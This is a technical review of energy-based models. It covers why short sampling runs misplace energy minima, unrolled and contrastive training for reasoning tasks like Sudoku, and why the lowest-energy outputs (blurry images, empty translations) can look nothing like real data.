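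For the fully trained machines, sample quality peaked when the number of sampling steps was about equal to k. This held for all six values of k and for several unrelated measures of quality, such as correlations between pixels and distances to the nearest real digit. The researchers report the same qualitative behaviour on their other datasets, which included faces, photographs and human genomes. In copies saved early in training, there was no peak, and a machine kept its sample quality however long it ran. The peak appeared after about 1,000 updates for k = 10, and only after about 100,000 for k = 10,000.

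The mixing time explains the delay. This is the number of steps a chain at equilibrium needs before its state no longer resembles an earlier one, and the researchers found that it grew throughout training. A separate comparison of chains from different starts showed the same trend. The mixing time passed 10 steps at about 1,000 updates, 500 steps at about 10,000 and 10,000 steps at about 100,000. Each time, the peak in quality appeared at around that point in training. Even 10,000 steps per update, far more than usual, was therefore enough for only the first half of training.

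Past the peak, the machine assigned a higher likelihood to its own samples than to real digits. The crossover came at about k steps, and the likelihood of the samples kept rising afterward. Long image chains also reach energies far below those of photographs, but the digit machine's outputs were different. With k = 100, a run of 118 steps gave a fair mix of all ten digits, but much longer runs gave almost nothing except vertical 1s, whether they started at random or at real digits.

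A well-formed 1 is a good output, so these low-energy points are not spurious minima. The machine has assigned far too much probability to one kind of real data, much as the short-run Gaussian model has a well in the right place with the wrong width. The fault is visible only in a whole batch of long-run samples, because each sample looks fine on its own.

### High likelihood without a single digit

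Decelle and colleagues also compared three ways of starting the training chains, using ten steps per update each time, and then sampled from the finished machines with random starts:

| Start of the training chains | Likelihood of the data | Samples from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Very low | Digits after 10 steps, too many 1s later |
| Training data (contrastive divergence) | High | No digits within 100,000 steps |
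| Previous chains (persistent) | About as high as with k = 10,000 | Digits only after a very long run, somewhat too many 0s |

The machine with the worst likelihood produced digits fastest, while the one trained with contrastive divergence had a high likelihood but could not produce a single digit. The researchers report that this failure persists with around 100 steps per update. They cite the usual explanation that contrastive divergence creates a well around each data point and leaves high barriers between the wells. Its training chains always start inside a well, so training doesn't create a path from a random image to a digit. Late in training, chains from random starts and chains from real digits never reached the same quality.

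A model can fail this way and still have a high likelihood, because likelihood measures only how much probability the model gives each real image. Hill and colleagues repeat an older argument for this by Theis and colleagues. Suppose a model puts a fraction w of its probability on a perfect copy of the data and the rest on worthless images. Its average log likelihood is then at most −log w below that of the perfect copy. If w is 1%, 99% of the samples are worthless, but the log likelihood is at most 4.6 lower, however many pixels the images have. That is a small difference for image models, whose log likelihoods often run to hundreds or thousands.

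The figure for contrastive divergence may also be unreliable because calculating a likelihood requires Z, which Decelle and colleagues had to estimate. They did so by gradually transforming samples from a flat energy into samples from the trained one. If this method misses deep wells, it tends to underestimate Z, which makes the likelihood look too high. The method is less reliable when chains started outside the wells rarely find them.

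Energy functions for photographs are also sensitive to where the chains start. Nijkamp and colleagues observed that if training chains start from data or stored samples, new chains from noise tend to produce images that all look alike. Hill and colleagues saw this on ImageNet even when chains were occasionally restarted from noise during training. Du and Mordatch, who also restarted some chains from noise, found that their unconditional model took a very long time to explore different kinds of image. They sampled from the last ten saved versions of the network together, which improved FID from 40.6 to 38.2.

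Sampling does work from some unfamiliar starting points. Du and Mordatch gave their ImageNet model a photograph of one class and the label of another, and the chain turned it into an image of the new class. They also repaired photographs with missing or corrupted pixels, although the depicted object changed in about 30% of cases. These starting photographs, even the damaged ones, are much closer to the stored samples used in training than random pixels are.

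### A transformer energy in 2026

In October 2026, *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* introduced TEM, an energy function that uses the transformer architecture found in language models. It works on a compressed form of each image, which represents a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 4,096 numbers. Its developers trained it with 40 Langevin steps per update and used 60 steps for their main results on ImageNet. They present being able to sample for longer than in training as an advantage, because it can improve the images without retraining.

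The evaluation at different run lengths used FID, the Inception Score, precision and recall. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier recognizes the images confidently and finds many classes among them. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

| Sampling steps | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
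|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 106.0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 176.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 221.1 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Going from 40 to 60 steps halves FID, so the best run is longer than the training run, unlike in the Boltzmann machines. The 40-step images still contain visible noise, which the extra steps remove. TEM's training also includes several terms besides the energy difference between data and samples, so the theory that puts the best length at k does not strictly apply. From 60 steps to 120, the longest run in the paper, FID gets worse while individual images keep getting sharper and more typical of their class.

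TEM's recall falls from the start, even while FID improves. Its developers say samples concentrate on a few high-density kinds of image, and compare this to a setting in diffusion models that trades variety for quality. The comparison is fair for runs of this length, since the images remain good. But the Boltzmann machines also lost variety once they ran past k. Du and Mordatch warned in 2019 that Langevin chains reach minima that artificially inflate the Inception Score, and TEM's Inception Score keeps rising as variety shrinks.

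The sampler's settings make a loss of variety likely. Each step moves the image by 500 times the gradient and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. By the formula in the first section, the temperature is 0.05²/(2 × 500), or 2.5 millionths. At such a low temperature, the procedure is close to pure minimization, so longer runs mostly take each image further toward the bottom of its well. The developers got a similar trade-off by keeping 40 steps and tripling the step size, which lowers the temperature further.

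TEM's developers started 99% of the 40-step training runs from a buffer of earlier samples, so an average training sample had been through about 100 runs, or 4,000 steps. But they drew a new class label for every run, so a chain might move toward a snail for 40 steps and toward a lemon for the next 40. Training therefore almost never followed the energy for one class for more than 40 steps at a time, and a longer run with a fixed label is outside the training regime.

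The evaluation used the same procedure. Of the usual 50,000 chains, only the first 5,000 started from noise, and the rest continued from buffered images. The scores therefore mostly reflect starts that resemble those in training. The sampler also rescales any state whose overall magnitude exceeds a limit that contains more than 99.99% of the training images. This keeps the chains out of distant regions where the energy might be spuriously low, but they can still reach spurious minima inside the limit. The developers found that a looser limit made the results slightly worse.

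A run of 120 steps is three times the training length. The shortest test of the long-run energies that Hill and colleagues trained in 2022 was nearly a thousand times longer than the 120-step run. TEM's figures therefore don't show whether its low-energy points would still be recognizable images after 100,000 steps.

The developers did test adding energies together, which is another departure from training. They trained a smaller version of TEM to draw an object at a given position in a simple computer-generated scene, then summed the energies for several positions. A classifier found the requested object in 95.6% of scenes with one position, but the success rate was only 76.6% with two positions and 27.4% with three. If each object succeeded or failed independently, the rates would be about 91% and 87%. The sampler never searched the summed energy during training, which could explain the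 shortfall, but crowded scenes may simply be harder. A diffusion model that combined positions in a similar way fell from 86.3% to 26.2%, so the problem is not specific to energies trained with short runs.

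## Do energies trained to produce answers in a few descent steps fail in the same way?

Energy functions trained to produce answers have one advantage over those trained to generate images, because each training input comes with a right answer. Unrolled training penalizes the distance between that answer and the endpoint of a short descent. But this loss can be zero even if the next step would move the candidate away from the answer. How much this matters depends largely on where the descents start.

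### How the starting points affect the minimum

Take the earlier bowl of adjustable steepness, now for a single input with right answer y:

E(ŷ) = a‖ŷ − m‖²/2

Each descent step of size η multiplies the distance to the lowest point m by 1 − ηa. After N steps a fraction q = (1 − ηa)ᴺ of the initial distance remains, and the endpoint is

ŷₙ = m + q(ŷ₀ − m)

If every descent starts at 0, it ends at (1 − q)m, which equals the answer y when the minimum m is at y/(1 − q). The loss can therefore be zero for any q below one, even if the minimum lies well beyond the answer. With an answer of 10 and ten steps that each cover 10% of the remaining distance, m is 15.35, the same misplaced minimum that short-run likelihood training produced.

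Now let the starts vary at random, with mean 0 and an average squared distance of s² from it. The average loss becomes

‖(1 − q)m − y‖² + q²s²

The second term is zero only if q is zero, meaning the endpoint no longer depends on the start. Minimizing the first term then sets m to y. Training from random starts therefore moves the minimum toward the answer, because descents from many places must all end at the same point. Likelihood training does not have this effect, since its endpoints should be as varied as the data.

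A similar argument works for energies that are not bowls. Suppose the right answer, y, is one of the starting points and the loss there is zero, so a descent from y is back at y after N steps. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers the energy unless the gradient is zero, so a descent can never return to a point it has left. The gradient at y must therefore be zero. A developer can make the answer a resting point by including it and its surroundings among the starting points. Some other point may still have lower energy, because an endpoint loss never compares the energies of two candidates.

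### Training on an unfinished descent

Researchers adopted endpoint losses mainly to save computation. The traditional alternative is to train on the true minimum y*, using a formula for how the minimum moves when the weights w change. If Q is the penalty on the prediction, its gradient is

dQ/dw = −(∂²E/∂w∂y) (∂²E/∂y²)⁻¹ (dQ/dy)

with everything on the right evaluated at y*. Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, points out that this formula assumes an exact minimum and an exact solution of a large system of linear equations. If the developer stops either calculation too early, the training gradient can be very inaccurate. On a small test problem, he tried tolerances from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸ and found that 10⁻⁴ was the loosest that worked.

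Domke instead defined the loss on the result of a fixed number of steps and worked out how to differentiate through them. He did this for gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and LBFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past gradients. In a test on cleaning up noisy black-and-white images, energies trained with only a few steps did worse than one trained at the true minimum. With 15 steps, the momentum and LBFGS versions caught up, and all three methods had test errors between 12.7% and 13.0%. Each energy was tested with the number of steps used in its training, so the results show how much training with few steps raises the error but not what would happen if the optimization ran longer.

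Domke also mentions that he could leave the step size at 1 for gradient descent, because learning adjusts the magnitude of the energy and therefore the effective step size. The same compensation occurs in the ramp example. Training with an endpoint loss can adjust how far a descent travels, whether or not there is a minimum at the end.

The history of structured prediction energy networks shows what developers gave up for this convenience. These networks handle tasks with many linked outputs, such as deciding which of several hundred labels apply to an item, and they find the outputs by gradient descent. In *Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2015), Belanger and McCallum trained them with a structured hinge loss, which has the form

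max over y′ of [Δ(y′, y) − E(x, y′) + E(x, y)]

where Δ measures how wrong the output y′ is. If this loss is zero, every wrong output has an energy at least Δ higher than the right one, so the right answer is the lowest point of the energy. The guarantee holds only if the search for the worst y′ succeeds. With a deep network, that search is hard too, and it may miss a wrong output with very low energy.

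In *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017) replaced the hinge loss with a loss on the endpoint of an unrolled descent. They report that training this way was substantially more accurate because it let them use more complicated energies with several minima. On image denoising and semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom in a sentence), approximate minimization of these energies beat exact minimization of simpler ones. This accuracy is a good reason to prefer the new loss, but the loss no longer requires the right answer to have the lowest energy, or even to be a minimum. Dai and Du also describe deep value networks, which keep a loss on the energies themselves because the network is trained to predict the score of each output.

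### Image restoration and learned stopping times

People who restore damaged images by minimizing an energy have long known that the best picture usually appears before the descent converges. Effland, Kobler and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *An Optimal Control Approach to Early Stopping Variational Methods for Image Restoration*, using a classic hand-built, untrained energy. One term penalizes distance from the noisy image, and another, with weight ν, penalizes the total variation between neighbouring pixels. They added noise to a 512-by-512 picture and ran gradient descent. For every value of ν, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures closeness to the clean original, rose to a maximum and then fell. The best result came after 26 steps. Beyond the peak, fine textures disappeared and smooth areas broke up into flat, stair-like patches.

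A small calculation shows how an energy with its minimum in the wrong place can still improve an image for a while. Take one detail of a picture, with a true strength of 2, and add noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the energy pulls this detail toward zero, as a smoothing energy does. When the descent has reduced the detail to a fraction q of its observed strength, the expected squared error is

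4(1 − q)² + q²

The error is 1 at the start, falls to 0.8 when q is 0.8, and rises to 4 at the minimum, where the detail is gone. It rises because the descent starts removing more signal than noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 instead, the best q is 0.5 and the descent takes about three times as long to get there, so no single stopping time is right for both noise levels.

Effland and colleagues made the stopping time T something that training could adjust, along with the energy. Their energy combined a fixed term for consistency with the damaged image and a learned term built from small image filters. They treated descent as a continuous motion x(t) and minimized

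½‖x(T) − clean image‖²

At the best T, a slightly longer or shorter run makes no difference to this loss. For a single image, setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

(x(T) − clean image) · (velocity of x at T) = 0

Effland and colleagues' theorem gives an equivalent condition as an integral over the whole path. At T, the image must either have come to rest or be moving at right angles to the remaining error. A continuous descent needs infinite time to come to rest at a minimum, so at any finite T the image is still moving. They report that the learned T was always finite, even when training was free to choose a longer one.

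They attribute this to the limits of the model. Energies of this form cannot capture everything about natural images, so training can do better by sending the descent past the clean image than by trying to put a minimum there. If they are right, a quality peak at some number of steps does not prove that short training caused the fault, because longer training would not help an energy that is too simple to have a minimum in the right place. Learning the stopping time is a way to get useful results from such an energy despite this flaw. Nijkamp and colleagues did something similar when they kept the short-run sampler and discarded the equilibrium. The number of steps and the kind of damage still have to match those used in training.

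Developers can also define the output as the point the iteration converges to, and train on that. *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2021) takes this approach to reconstructing images from linear measurements. It offers guarantees of convergence, which the widely used unrolled methods lack, according to the paper. With such a guarantee, extra steps do no harm once the iteration has converged, but whether the result is a good image still depends on the training.

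### Running longer on harder problems

IREM, the unrolled method described in the first section, was designed to take more descent steps on harder problems, so stopping after a fixed number defeats its purpose. In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, Du, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the network with five steps on tasks such as adding vectors, inverting matrices and finding shortest paths. At test time they continued until the energy stopped changing. They warn that five steps may end far from the minimum, so a longer run, which gets closer to it, may make the answer worse.

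Their remedy was to start some training descents from IREM's replay buffer. The others started from random points. Random starts were enough to put the minimum at the answer in the bowl example, but they seldom come near an answer that consists of many numbers. In the addition task, the answer is a list of 400 numbers, each the sum of two random numbers between −1 and 1, and each coordinate of the start is another random number in that range. The distance between start and answer is typically 20 and almost never below 17. Without the buffer, training would get near the answer only in the last steps of its own descents.

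In an ablation on shortest paths, adding the buffer reduced the mean squared error from 0.0491 to 0.0287. The ablation gives only one error figure for each version, not the error at different numbers of steps, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from staying accurate over longer runs.

IREM's shortcut of differentiating through only the last step cut memory use by about two thirds, and the error fell slightly, to 0.0274. The shortcut also changes what training demands of the energy. If the second-to-last point ŷₙ₋₁ counts as fixed, the loss is zero when

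η∇E(x, ŷₙ₋₁) = ŷₙ₋₁ − y

The right-hand side is, up to scale, the gradient of a bowl centred on the answer. Training therefore pushes the energy to resemble this bowl at each point where a last step begins. Once the buffer supplies points very close to y, the gradient there has to be close to zero. This may be why the shortcut did not reduce accuracy.

In Du and colleagues' tests, extra steps helped more often than they hurt. On the vector and matrix tasks, IREM's error kept falling as the number of steps grew, while several competing iterative networks got worse. They also trained IREM to remove noise from photographs and tested it on noisier ones than it had seen in training. With noise of strength 65, running up to 30 steps improved the result, and with strength 75, running up to 100 steps improved it further. At that strength, IREM reached a PSNR of 23.43, against 18.62 for the best competitor.

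These figures are weaker evidence for a correct minimum than they appear. The calculation for image restoration showed that a noisier picture takes longer to reach its best state even if the minimum is useless, so a run that is still improving at step 100 may not have reached its best state yet. Du and colleagues also tuned the step size at test time until the energy fell smoothly. Harder problems needed smaller steps, so a hundred steps on a harder problem can cover less distance than a hundred on an easier one. The training step size, by contrast, hardly mattered. When they varied it from 10 to 1,000, the error on harder addition problems stayed between 0.0020 and 0.0025, as one would expect if the network rescales its energy to compensate.

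### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, avoided unrolling altogether. Their method, IRED, borrows from diffusion models. Training adds random noise ε to the right answer and asks the gradient of the energy to match the noise:

loss = ‖∇E(x, √(1 − σ²) y + σε) − ε‖²

A step against this gradient moves the candidate back toward the answer. IRED learns one energy for each of ten noise levels σ. To solve a problem, it starts from pure noise and descends on the smoothest energy first, then on sharper ones, accepting a step only if it lowers the energy. Training on this loss never runs a descent, so there is no trained number of steps to exceed. The training regime consists of the noisy answers at which the loss has set the gradient.

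As Du, Mao and Tenenbaum acknowledge, correct gradients around the answer don't guarantee that the answer is the lowest point overall. Gradients can be right around the correct answer while a deeper well lies elsewhere. They therefore added a contrastive loss, which compares the energy E⁺ of the right answer with the energy E⁻ of a wrong one:

loss = −log[exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻))] = log[1 + exp(E⁺ − E⁻)]

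The loss is 0.13 if the wrong answer's energy is 2 higher than the right answer's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training makes the wrong answers by corrupting the right one. For the matrix tasks, it then runs two descent steps on the corrupted answers, so that the right answer is compared with low-energy wrong ones. Like the hinge loss, the contrastive loss depends on the energies of answers and not on where descent ends, and it can only correct the energies of wrong answers included in training.

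In the published results, IRED's accuracy never falls as the number of steps increases. On matrix inversion, increasing the steps from 10 to 40 reduced the error from 0.0096 to 0.0095 on ordinary problems and from 0.2110 to 0.2063 on harder ones. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum call the second improvement substantial, though it is only about 2%. The effect was much larger on Sudoku puzzles with fewer given digits than in training, where taking several steps on each energy instead of one raised accuracy from 45.1% to 59.7%. Adding the contrastive loss raised it to 62.1%. For shortest paths of the kind seen in training, the same two changes raised the success rate from 80.7% to 88.6% and then to 92.6%.

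The contrastive loss reduced false minima but did not eliminate them. In some of IRED's Sudoku failures, an invalid board had lower energy than the correct one. A better optimizer would make such failures more likely because it would find the invalid board more often.

Adding several energies together may also create such minima. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, trained an energy on single rows of a chessboard and reused it for columns and diagonals, to place eight queens so that none attacks another. They warn that as the number of energies grows, the sum may develop minima at invalid solutions, and they propose further training on the sum. During a search they keep many candidates and repeatedly replace those with high energy with copies of those with low energy. With 1,024 candidates, 97 of 100 boards were valid, against 41 for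 the best competing method. The procedure helps a search escape shallow minima, but it also concentrates the candidates in the deepest ones, which is useful only if those correspond to valid boards.

### Training a descent to come to rest

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) returned to unrolled training in *Energy-Based Reasoners* and added several protections against the failure that Du and colleagues warned about. Their energy function takes a hidden state z as input instead of a finished answer, and a separate layer translates z into the answer. Descent starts from random noise. Each training iteration runs a block of descent steps and then updates the network, and the next iteration continues from the point the descent reached. For Sudoku, a training run lasts at most four iterations.

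The loss applies to the last seven states of each block, with more weight on the later ones, so the answer must be right for several steps in a row, not just at the end of the block. After each step, the method rescales the state to a fixed length, so all states lie on a sphere. A smooth function on a sphere always has a minimum, so descent cannot lower the energy without limit, though it can still stop at the wrong point.

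The number of steps in a block varies at random between 15 and 21 (between 7 and 15 in the first block), and the step size varies between 200 and 250. In the bowl example, a descent from 0 ends at the answer only if m = y/(1 − q), where q depends on both the number of steps and their size. If these vary, a single m can satisfy the condition every time only when q is negligible and m is at y. Randomizing the descent therefore discourages the same false solution as randomizing the start. When Chen and colleagues fixed the step size, single-run accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, fell from 98.96% to 97.59%, more than doubling the share of unsolved puzzles. Their ablations don't isolate the effect of randomizing the number of steps.

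The most unusual protection is a convergence loss. It uses r, the average change in the state per step near the end of a block, relative to the size of the state. A sigmoid function σ turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ((δ − r)/κ)

For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05. The loss is −log p if the decoded answer is correct and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong. If the state still changes by 5% per step, p is 0.98, and the loss is 0.02 for a correct answer and 4.0 for a wrong one. If it changes by 45% per step, the two losses swap. Training therefore favors descents that settle at correct answers and keep moving at wrong ones. Because the movement at the end of a descent depends on the gradient there, this loss does too. The endpoint loss had no such term. The standard for convergence is loose, however, since a state that changes by a fifth of its size at every step still gets a p above 0.5,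 although random noise added at each step causes some of that movement.

Without the convergence loss, accuracy dropped from 98.96% to 45.32%. Training also uses the convergence measure to decide when to stop a run, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy dropped because the energy lost its minima at the right answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting in the absence of any other stopping mechanism. When they trained a separate output to decide when to stop, as earlier puzzle solvers do, accuracy recovered to 92.42%. Each of these ablations used a single training run.

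### Accuracy at sixteen times the trained length

Chen and colleagues tested the finished energy on 422,786 Sudoku puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if all 81 cells were correct. Each test iteration had 21 steps:

| Iterations | Descent steps | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the lowest-energy run of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 168 | 92.04% | 99.15% |
| 16 | 336 | 96.83% | 99.69% |
| 32 | 672 | 98.74% | 99.84% |
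| 64 | 1,344 | 99.41% | 99.90% |

A training run of four iterations contains at most 78 steps, and the longest test run has about 17 times as many. Accuracy rises throughout, whereas the outputs of the short-run image models and Boltzmann machines deteriorated. However, the added noise shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05 during a run. If this schedule stretches to fit a longer run, some of the gain comes from reducing the noise more slowly.

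For Sudoku, a test of early stopping gives good evidence that correct answers sit at real minima. Chen and colleagues stopped each run as soon as the gradient fell below 0.2, which cut the average run from 64 iterations to 5.6. Accuracy was 99.41% either way, so the remaining iterations apparently did not move solved boards away from the correct answer. This makes it unlikely that accuracy rose only because unsolved puzzles reached the answer faster than solved ones drifted away.

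A model does not need an energy for its accuracy to keep rising with more iterations. TRM, an earlier puzzle solver that applies a network repeatedly without computing an energy, improved from 79.3% accuracy at 8 iterations to 92.1% at 320.

The other tasks provide less evidence about longer runs. Chen and colleagues tested queen placement and graph colouring with the same maximum number of iterations as in training. For those tasks, they also started some training descents from partly or fully correct solutions, which trains the energy to hold a correct answer in place. On mazes, they trained with six iterations and tested with 16, but they don't report accuracy at each number of iterations.

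### How well the energy identifies correct answers

Some descents still settle at spurious minima. A small gradient shows that a run has come to rest, but not that its answer is correct. Chen and colleagues found that solved Sudoku runs ended at lower energies than unsolved ones. Choosing the lowest-energy run among several picked the right answer more often than choosing the one with the smallest gradient, and nearly as often as a selector that knew the right answers. After eight iterations, choosing among five runs reduced the failure rate from 7.96% to 0.85%.

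Choosing the lowest-energy run of five helped much less on mazes, where the task is to find a shortest path. It raised the success rate from 94.07% for a single run to 94.77%, counting any shortest path as correct. In an early version of the maze energy, a path with an unnecessary detour could also have lower energy than the shortest path. The energy was a sum of contributions from all the cells, and training had made the contributions of path cells negative, so adding cells to a path could lower its energy. The researchers fixed this by forcing every contribution to be positive. The problem had not shown up in Sudoku because every finished board has the same number of filled cells.

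They could recognize and repair this fault because they knew the shortest path was the right answer. The convergence loss also requires knowing whether each training answer is correct. For a Sudoku puzzle with one solution, a developer can check this by comparing the answer with the solution. A photograph or a paragraph of text has no single correct version, so a developer would need some other way to judge answers, and any errors in those judgments would affect where the energy's minima lie. Chen and colleagues say their results are limited to structured puzzles and leave open whether the method extends to language or planning.

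Their selection tests also involve little search, comparing at most 20 runs per problem, all ordinary descents from the same kind of random start. An energy can rank the endpoints of these runs well and still have lower values at states that such descents almost never reach.

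## Why can the lowest-energy points look nothing like the data?

Short training runs are only one reason a search for low energy can end at worthless outputs. Translation models learn their probabilities without running a sampler, yet the translation to which they assign the highest probability is often empty. There are at least three other possible causes. First, even a perfectly learned density may peak at a point unlike any typical sample. Second, training leaves the energy largely undetermined in regions that neither the data nor the negative samples reach. Third, a search for low energy tends to select outputs whose energy the network has underestimated.

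### The peak of a correct density

Apart from a constant, the energy of a standard Gaussian is E(x) = ‖x‖²/2, and its lowest point, the mode, is at 0. Suppose the Gaussian has 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a 32-by-32 colour image. The squared coordinates of a sample average about 1, so they add up to about 3,072. A sample therefore lies about 55 units from the mode and has an energy near 1,536. The standard deviation of that energy is only 39, so in practice no sample has an energy near the mode's energy of 0. As images, the samples would look like static and the mode would be plain grey.

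The density at the mode is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample, but there is hardly any space near the mode. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, so the probability of finding a sample at that distance is proportional to

r³⁰⁷¹ exp(−r²/2)

which peaks at r = 55.4.

The same energy gap appears in narrow wells. If the energy is a sum of terms aᵢxᵢ²/2, each direction contributes ½ on average at temperature 1, however steep it is. A minimum can therefore have far lower energy than the data without being spurious. The bottom of a narrow well looks much like the samples around it, and for a Sudoku puzzle it is the answer the user wants. But if the well is wide, the bottom lacks the variation that makes a sample look real.

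Fine detail in photographs behaves somewhat like the Gaussian's coordinates. The difference between two neighbouring pixels can be positive or negative but is most often close to zero, so the most probable amount of detail is none. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the highest-density images in diffusion models. They ran the usual noisy generation process down to a chosen noise level, then continued without adding noise, which steers toward the most probable image that could follow. This method finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data. On CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples was as probable as the image it found.

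These high-density images were blank if the researchers stopped adding noise early, cartoon-like if they stopped midway, and blurry if they stopped late. The training data contained no cartoons. In a model of 256-by-256-pixel faces, the high-density images had log-likelihoods up to 5 bits per pixel value higher than ordinary samples, or nearly a million bits for a whole image. Blurring a real photograph always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Karczewski and colleagues also found a 97% correlation between low likelihood and large compressed file size, but much of that correlation probably arose because their test set included images at seven levels of blur.

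A correct density could be higher for blurred images, but the network's errors may also raise their estimated density, because they are unlike the images it was trained on. The same explanation may apply to PixelCNN++ and Glow, which assigned higher densities to single-colour images than to photographs in Du and Mordatch's test, although neither model was trained using short sampling runs.

### The empty translation

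A translation model predicts one word at a time, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of the word probabilities. The negative logarithm of this product serves as an energy. Every added word lowers the product, so a search can discard a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete one found so far. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used this property to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. It compared this exact search with greedy search, which takes the most probable next word each time, and beam search, which keeps the ten best partial translations. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

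| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Practical systems work because their search usually fails to find the lowest energy. Even a somewhat better search makes the output worse. *Neural Machine Translation*, a 2019 review, reports that quality peaks at a beam size of ten and falls with larger beams because the translations become too short.

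Part of this mismatch could occur even in a perfect model. Suppose a long sentence can be translated in two equally good ways at each of twenty places. It then has about a million good translations, none with a probability above one in a million. If the training data contain enough faulty pairs to give the empty translation a probability of one in 100,000, it is the most probable single output, although random sampling would almost never produce it. In line with this, Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

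They nevertheless regard the empty translations as a serious model error, caused by a bias toward short outputs. When they ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, exact search still returned many that were less than half as long as the source. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search no longer harmed quality, scoring 37.9 on about half of the test set against 37.0 for beam search. A larger, highly tuned model preferred the empty translation for only 25.8% of sentences, which suggests that better training can remove a good part of the problem.

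### Regions that training never visits

Nijkamp and colleagues showed that short-run training can match its samples to the data and still learn the wrong density. Kim and Ye (2022), in *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models*, studied how this affects the energy of outputs unlike the data. They start from the fact that if the coordinates of a high-dimensional point are independent and follow the same distribution, its distance from the origin is almost always close to one value. The uniform noise images described earlier lie about 32 units from plain grey, with a standard deviation of only 0.26, while a plain black image is 55 units from grey. Training chains that start from such noise therefore do not start near grey or black.

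Short-run training needs only for the energy to slope down from this thin shell to the data. Kim and Ye conclude that the energy can take any value outside the shell, the data and the paths between them. A network's values there depend on how it generalizes, so deep wells are possible but not guaranteed.

They also trained an energy on two narrow clusters of points on a line, at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The samples from 40-step chains matched the data, but the learned density had two wide peaks of very different heights. As a result, much of the empty space had a higher density than half of the region containing data. The heights were wrong because each chain ended in the energy well where it started, however deep the other one was.

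The peaks were too wide because the chains ran at a temperature of 0.1, so training matched the sharpened density exp(−10E) to the data. The density exp(−E) is therefore the tenth root of the data density, up to a constant, and its peaks are √10 (about 3.2) times as wide. A replay buffer didn't help because the buffered chains also stayed in their wells.

In a larger experiment, Kim and Ye trained energy functions on images of clothing and used them to detect other kinds of images. They set the detection threshold for a true-positive rate of 95%. Random guessing would then also have a false-positive rate of 95%. With short-run training, the false-positive rate was 97.7% for handwritten digits, 50.6% for Japanese characters, 12.3% for letters and 0% for noise, which is where short-run chains usually start.

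Replacing the chains with low-energy points required to stay a minimum distance apart lowered the rate for digits to 2.2%. Choosing different negative samples can therefore correct large errors away from the data. The new method also avoids the low sampling temperature, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from covering more of the space. No one searched the improved energy function for worthless images with low energy.

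### How a search selects errors

Suppose N outputs are equally good and should have equal energies, but the network adds an independent error to each, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Choosing the lowest energy then means choosing the largest downward error, M. For any positive t,

exp(t × average of M) ≤ average of exp(tM) ≤ N exp(t²σ²/2)

The left inequality holds because the exponential curves upward, and the right one because exp(tM) cannot exceed the sum of the corresponding terms for all N outputs. Taking logarithms gives

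average of M ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). The best of 100 outputs therefore gains at most 3.0σ on average, the best of a million 5.3σ, and the best of a trillion 7.4σ, and all of this gain is error.

If the outputs also differ in true quality, part of the gain is real. When quality is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, independently of the errors, the real part averages τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the apparent gain. The chosen output is then better than average, but not by as much as its energy indicates, which is a mild case of Goodhart's law. The search can end at a worthless output only if errors are larger where quality is low, which is likely in regions that training never covered.

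Random candidates exploit errors slowly, but a gradient does so very quickly. Over short distances an energy is roughly linear, with a slope gᵢ for each pixel value. Moving every value by δ in its downhill direction lowers the energy by

δ(|g₁| + |g₂| + … )

If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical change is only

δ√(g₁² + g₂² + … )

With 3,072 slopes of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the downhill step lowers the energy by 3.1, which makes the image about 22 times as probable. A random step typically changes the energy by 0.055, so the downhill step's drop is 55 standard deviations of a random step's change. By the bound above, one would need at least e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, random candidates to expect a drop that large.

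### Adversarial examples and fooling images

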